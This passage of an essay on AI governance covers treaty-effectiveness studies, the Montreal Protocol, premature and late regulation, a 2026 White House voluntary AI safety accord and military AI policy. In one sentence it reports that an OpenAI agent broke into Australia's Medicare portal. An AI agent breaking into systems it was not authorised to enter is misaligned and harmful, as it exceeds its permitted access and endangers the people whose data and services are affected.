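Human rights research has a further difficulty because scholars often score governments using reports by monitors such as Amnesty International. Over time, monitors have become better at finding abuse and stricter about what they hold governments responsible for. Suppose police tortured 100 prisoners in 1985 and monitors learned of 20, then tortured 50 in 2005 and monitors learned of 40. Torture would have halved while recorded torture doubled. After correcting for changes in reporting, *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) finds that ratifying human rights treaties goes with more respect for human rights. This casts doubt on one part of the case against the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the fall in Amnesty ratings, but it doesn't explain the rise in child labour.

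The review also left out bilateral treaties, so it has no direct evidence on the agreement that might matter most for AI, one between the United States and China. Its finding that treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them is mildly encouraging, however. Poirier told Nautilus that groups of fewer than about five had more impact than very large ones.

Studies that measure outcomes such as smoking rates would probably miss some benefits of treaties. When the tobacco company Philip Morris brought an international claim against Uruguay over its cigarette rules, the government relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and won in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the convention as "of paramount importance" to that defence.

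The review is still the best general evidence available. It should make people more sceptical of any promise that a treaty will work, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular treaty will fail.

### The ozone treaty

The usual counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its 197 parties include every country that ever produced large amounts of these chemicals, and they have eliminated almost all of the chemicals it restricts.

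The protocol made it expensive to stay out, because members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay to convert their factories. Governments could also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without another round of ratification. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. The protocol was a great success despite the poor average for environmental treaties, but it still supports the finding on enforcement, since its trade restrictions were a real penalty.

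DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty "remarkably particular", which cautions against treating it as a general model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the conditions that helped it: a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made joining attractive to developing countries. By comparison, AI develops faster, involves more varied actors, and has more immediate consequences for competition.

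The first condition is probably overstated. Diplomats adopted the protocol in September 1987, shortly before scientists announced the measurements that tied the hole over Antarctica to these chemicals. The diplomats could act on incomplete evidence partly because they could change the limits later. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun may therefore be less of an obstacle to an AI treaty than it seems. The lack of a substitute is more serious, because chemical companies could sell replacements for the banned products, but a company barred from training a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell.

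### When the law comes too early

International lawyers have sometimes prepared for technologies that never arrived. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024) gives three examples of lawyers who "jump the gun", including two from the Cold War. In the 1950s they debated a "Center of the Earth Treaty", although the centre is about 6,400 kilometres down and the deepest hole ever drilled reaches about 12. In the 1960s and 1970s they discussed a global regime for weather control, which is still impossible on a large scale. The weather debate had some use, because the United States had seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to prolong the rains, and in 1976 governments agreed on a convention against using such techniques as weapons.

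The third example, the rules for deep-seabed mining, did damage. In the 1970s companies expected to soon be collecting metal-rich lumps from the ocean floor, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea included detailed rules on who could mine and how to share the proceeds. The United States refused to sign, largely because of these rules, and most industrial countries did not join until governments revised them in 1994. Thirty years after the convention, nobody had begun commercial mining.

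A premature rule does little harm when nobody cares about the subject, but it can do a lot of harm inside a treaty that people need for other reasons. This could happen with AI if negotiators tried to settle how to share the profits of superintelligence and how to contain dangerous models in the same treaty. But an early rule can also work. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have adopted them widely.

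### When the law comes too late

Waiting also has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its effects well enough to regulate it. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and powerful interests defend it, so it is hard to change.

Maas thinks nuclear weapons show the harm a missed opportunity can do. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and its failure delayed effective governance by decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it took a decade to gain a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and its inspectors didn't get much stronger powers until 1997. The Baruch Plan came early enough, however, and failed because the Soviet Union rejected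 its terms, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

The Council of Europe's AI convention gives a rough idea of how far treaties lag behind AI. The committee began work in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, a week before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, about a month before an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The text has aged fairly well because it doesn't depend on any particular kind of model, but that is partly because it requires so little.

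Negotiation is slow even when every government has just lived through the problem. After COVID-19, countries spent more than three years negotiating a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in May 2025 but left for later an important annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. *Costing the intergovernmental negotiating body (INB) process* puts the cost of the talks at $201 million, about 0.6% of the average estimate of what the world needs to spend each year on preparing for pandemics, so the delay seems the greater concern.

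Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate, regulators can hire staff or courts can assign responsibility. They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, without licensing every model. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies would start it without waiting for unanimity, and the United States and China could join later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that some proposals favour two-country treaties as more achievable in the short term. These approaches would be faster, but a coalition without the United States or China could do little to restrain their companies.

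The statistics give one reason to worry less about slow ratification. In the studies that Hoffman and colleagues combined, effects were largest when measured from signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier thinks the attention and contact between officials during negotiations may matter more than the later legal steps. Another explanation is that governments often change their laws before they ratify, so studies that measure from a later date miss the change. Either way, an AI treaty could have some effect before it formally binds anyone, though a government that signed only for appearances would probably do nothing.

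### A voluntary accord with deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 avoided most of these delays by being voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and make a board committee responsible for overseeing the results.

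The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force, the White House published dates for all six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The first two columns of the table follow Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
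| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What powers the team has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check compliance | Whether the meeting happens |

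The accord's first deadline comes 93 days after the companies sign it, sooner than would be possible under any treaty. The accord is also broader than the EU AI Act in one respect, because it covers models during training even if the company never sells them.

The accord's weakness is enforcement. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. A company without an auditor on 1 January may be embarrassed, but the accord provides no penalty, whereas a company that ignored its duties under the AI Act could face a large fine.

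The Federal Trade Commission might still treat a broken promise as deception. Most of the accord's wording is too loose to support such a case, but The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a firmer closing sentence, in which the companies say they "are committed to doing this". The new dates also help, because it is much easier to prove that a company missed a deadline than that its controls were not robust. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the dates, and nothing obliges the commission to act.

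Voluntary promises can lead to laws or substitute for them. The accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into legislation. Crowell & Moring point out that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and that three years later the models were much more powerful and the risks more worrying. Meanwhile, several US states passed binding laws on AI transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois required safety audits. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the accord's principles, so if it passes, the companies will already have some practice in following them.

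The accord also creates an antitrust risk for the companies. They promised to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over their alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could grant them an exemption by statute, which a voluntary pact can't do.

### The case against starting from law

Some critics think lawyers come in too early, asking which law applies before anyone has worked out what the problem is. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, writes that discussions of military AI "myopically tend to start at law". In practice, this has meant starting with the laws of war, which direct attention to weapons, although much military AI isn't a weapon.

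A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. If an intelligence agency's software ranks phone numbers by how likely their owners are to be enemy fighters, and the agency sends the list to the air force, lawyers would review the missile but not necessarily the software, even though a mistake in the list could kill the wrong person. Rosen adds that breaches would be hard to prove, because many weapons work with or without AI and outsiders can rarely tell whether an army used it in a particular strike.

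Rosen proposes relying more on policy, including rules of engagement, codes of conduct and the Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding text that more than 50 countries had endorsed by August 2024. The prediction that a treaty on autonomous weapons was unlikely has held up, since the Geneva conference of November 2026 couldn't even agree to use the word "negotiate". But if outsiders can't verify that an army is obeying a treaty, they can't verify that it is following a declaration either. China, Russia and Israel had also not endorsed this one. Rules of engagement are more promising because they are orders, and an army can punish soldiers who disobey them, but it can also rewrite them overnight without telling anyone.

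Rosen accepts that existing law applies to military AI and, in theory, gives adequate protection when armies comply with it. The criticism is therefore mostly about what that law doesn't cover, such as intelligence work and decisions outside armed conflict. Finding those gaps requires someone who knows what the law covers, which is a reason for lawyers to work with military and policy specialists from the start.

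*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* starts with whether a problem needs an international institution at all. It uses the theory of rational institutional design, which holds that states should fit an institution to the problem it has to solve. For example, if countries used different formats for reporting AI incidents, all of them would gain from a common format and none would have much reason to abandon it, so a technical standard might be enough. A limit on training also needs inspections and penalties, because each country could gain by cheating.

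This distinction may also explain part of the statistical evidence. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners lose sales and can retaliate with tariffs. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments lose much less and have little reason to punish it. That would help explain why Hoffman and colleagues found that trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement mechanisms, while human rights treaties generally didn't work.

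Asking about the problem first is difficult partly because governments disagree about what it is. At the UN, some states want protection from dangerous models while others mainly want access to useful ones, so they would have to negotiate which problem to solve. The essay's example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, and years of talks on that fairly well-defined subject have not produced a treaty.

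Governments can also start with a vague legal text and define the problem later. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical. It mainly committed governments to cooperate on research and share information, and allowed them to add protocols. They agreed on the first limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.
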